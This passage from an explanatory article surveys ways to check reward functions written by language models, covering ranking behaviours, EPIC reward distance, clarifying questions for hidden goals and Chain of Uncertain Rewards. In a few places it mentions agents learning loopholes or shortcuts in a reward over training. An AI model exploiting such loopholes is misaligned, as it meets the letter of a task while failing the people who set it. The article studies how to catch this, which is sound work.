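People don't need to rank many behaviours if the behaviours are varied. In the Hungry Thirsty world, scores based on 12 behaviours closely tracked scores based on 1,200. Muslimani and colleagues got varied behaviours from agents they had partly trained on different rewards.

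### Does the score help people?

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for that world. Participants chose the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the scores. A chart comparing the two rankings raised this to 95%. Participants also found the task less demanding with the scores.

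The "expert" ranking in this study came from the task metric, which the researchers also used to judge the trained agents. The result therefore shows that the score helps people find a reward that fits a known preference, but not that a real person's ranking would reflect everything that person cares about.

In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 other practitioners had the harder job of choosing the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags. One of the researchers had provided the preferences by comparing 148 pairs of video clips. All participants saw the returns for each clip, but only six also saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

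With such small groups, the size of the difference is uncertain. The score also didn't make the work much quicker, since participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it. When a program learned the weights from the 148 comparisons, the success rate was 70%, compared with 100% for the simulator's standard reward.

The researchers assumed that the eight quantities were enough to describe the task. If a reward for a robot arm has no term for force, changing the weights won't add one. A ranking can still reveal the omission, but only if the examples include both a gentle and a rough movement and the person ranking them can tell the difference.

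Other systems replace some of this human work. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, a vision-language model compares earlier agents, and its preferences are stored. A program then scores new reward functions against those preferences and trains agents only on the best, so any mistakes in the comparisons affect which reward functions the system tries.

*PROF* (2025) ranks generated reward code by how often it scores recorded expert behaviour above other recorded behaviour and above copies with random noise added. This should catch a reversed sign in the reward. It is less likely to catch a loophole, because random noise rarely produces the kind of shortcut that an agent learns over millions of steps.

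### Measuring the distance between rewards

Researchers can also compare two reward functions directly, without ranking or training. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) why watching a trained agent isn't enough. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

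Their measure, called EPIC, first removes the effect of any potential-based shaping. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Shaping changes the first term and the averages by opposite amounts, so it cancels out. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is

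√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

In the example with three states, suppose that arriving in A, B or C is worth 2, 1 and 0 to the user, while the reward function gives 2, 0 and 1. If each state counts equally, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5. The distance shows a clear difference even though the agent's behaviour looks perfect.

Shaping also affects the comparison of Eureka's rewards with expert ones. Ma and colleagues correlated the rewards without removing shaping, so two rewards with the same best policy could have had a low correlation. Some of the apparent novelty of Eureka's rewards may therefore be due to differences in shaping.

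Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward. The limit is

16K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the rewards, and K is large if the sample of transitions poorly covers what trained agents do. For a world with 16 states and four actions, a uniform sample guarantees only that K is at most 1,024, which makes the limit too loose to be useful unless the distance is tiny. *STARC* (2023) proves a further weakness, that no fixed multiple of an EPIC-like distance limits the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. If few transitions are available, the distance is also hard to estimate, a problem that *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses.

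The biggest obstacle is that EPIC needs a trusted reward to compare against, and someone who had one would rarely need a language model to write another. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing many candidate rewards and trusting the largest group of similar ones, since different methods produced the same result. That reasoning is much weaker if one language model wrote all the candidates, because they may share an omission.

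### Asking about hidden goals

If a requirement is missing from the instruction, the simplest remedy is to ask the user. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether language models can find hidden goals by asking questions. They created 500 planning problems in five domains, such as stacking blocks (Blocksworld), delivering packages (Driverlog) and operating planetary rovers. In each problem, a simulated person has four or five goals on average but has told the robot only about two. The person also has false beliefs about the starting situation.

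The language model was given the robot's goals, both versions of the situation, and the plan the person expected the robot to follow, and had to list all the person's goals. In one experiment it answered straight away. In the other it first wrote questions, which a DeepSeek model with access to the true goals answered.

The table shows how often the list was exactly right, with nothing missing and nothing added. The prompts differ only in the added answers:

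| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with answers | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking helped a lot in Blocksworld, but it made Qwen worse in the other four domains. With a differently worded prompt, Gemma improved in all five domains and Qwen in three. Both models did worst on the satellite problems, where the person had left out the most.

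A likely reason for the losses is that the answers led the models to add goals the person didn't have. The share of Qwen's lists with such goals rose from 11% to 36% on average, and from 12% to 51% in Childsnack. In a reward function, an added goal could make an agent waste effort or avoid something harmless.

The study doesn't show how well the models would do with real people. DeepSeek's answers often listed the hidden goals outright, which left little to infer, and others were false, such as one that called the robot's list of goals "exhaustive". The models that asked the questions were also fairly small. None asked anything without being told to, although the prompts in the experiment that tested this called for a final answer.

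### Comparing drafts of the same reward

*Chain of Uncertain Rewards* looks for doubt in the code itself. Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, has a language model write several versions of each reward component, such as speed or stability. A program then gives the component an uncertainty score:

U = 1 − max(similarity of the text, similarity of the meaning).

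Another neural network estimates how similar the versions are in meaning. If they differ a lot, U is high and the language model rewrites the component. Bayesian optimisation, a standard search method, then tunes the numbers in each component separately.

Mo tested the system on the same 29 simulated robot tasks as Eureka:

| System | Normalised score, 9 Isaac Gym tasks | Success rate, 20 two-handed tasks |
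|---|---|---|
| Expert rewards | 1.00 | 45.9% |
| Eureka | 2.66 | 55.3% |
| Text2Reward | 2.78 | 56.9% |
| Chain of Uncertain Rewards | 5.62 | 65.6% |

With the uncertainty scores, reaching a given performance took 20% less training. Tuning the components separately gave an Isaac Gym score 12.4% higher than tuning the whole reward at once. Mo reports only averages for the main comparison, so a single task, such as opening the cabinet, could account for much of the difference in the normalised score.

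These results measure success by the task metrics, and Mo did not check the rewards against what people wanted. The uncertainty score, U, can also miss serious mistakes. The lines "reward -= distance" and "reward += distance" have opposite effects but differ in only one of 18 characters. Their text similarity is about 0.94, so U can't be higher than 0.06. If every version leaves out a limit on force, the omission doesn't raise the score.

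### What people have to supply

| Method | What people supply | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking behaviours | An order for about a dozen examples | Wrong weights, and requirements that some examples violate | Anything the examples don't show |
| Expert recordings | Examples of good behaviour | Rewards that score experts badly | Loopholes unlike any recording |
| Reward distance | A trusted reward function | Differences that don't yet affect behaviour | Omissions in the trusted reward |
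| Inverse reward design | The training situations and a range of possible intentions | Situations the author didn't consider | Mistakes in familiar situations |
| Clarifying questions | Answers | Goals the user never stated | Subjects the model doesn't ask about |
| Comparing drafts | A task metric | Parts that the model writes inconsistently | Omissions that all drafts share |

Some problems appear only after training, such as the humanoid's gait, the share of calls each group of mothers received, and the weak relationship between reward and success in the students' sliding task.

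Some mismatches are easy to find before training. ARCHIE's instructions were for the robot to lift a vial without touching its carrier, but the reward code did not account for contact with the carrier. A tester could record two successful lifts, one in which the gripper brushes the carrier and one in which it doesn't. If the recordings are otherwise the same, they receive the same reward. If the reward orders five other pairs correctly, this tie lowers the alignment score from 1 to 5/√(6 × 5) ≈ 0.91.

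A drop that small is easy to overlook, so whoever runs the test should look at the individual pairs as well as the score. The user also has to think of the carrier before making the recordings. Here the instruction mentioned it, but if it hadn't, a question such as "Is there anything the gripper must not touch?" could have reminded the user of it.
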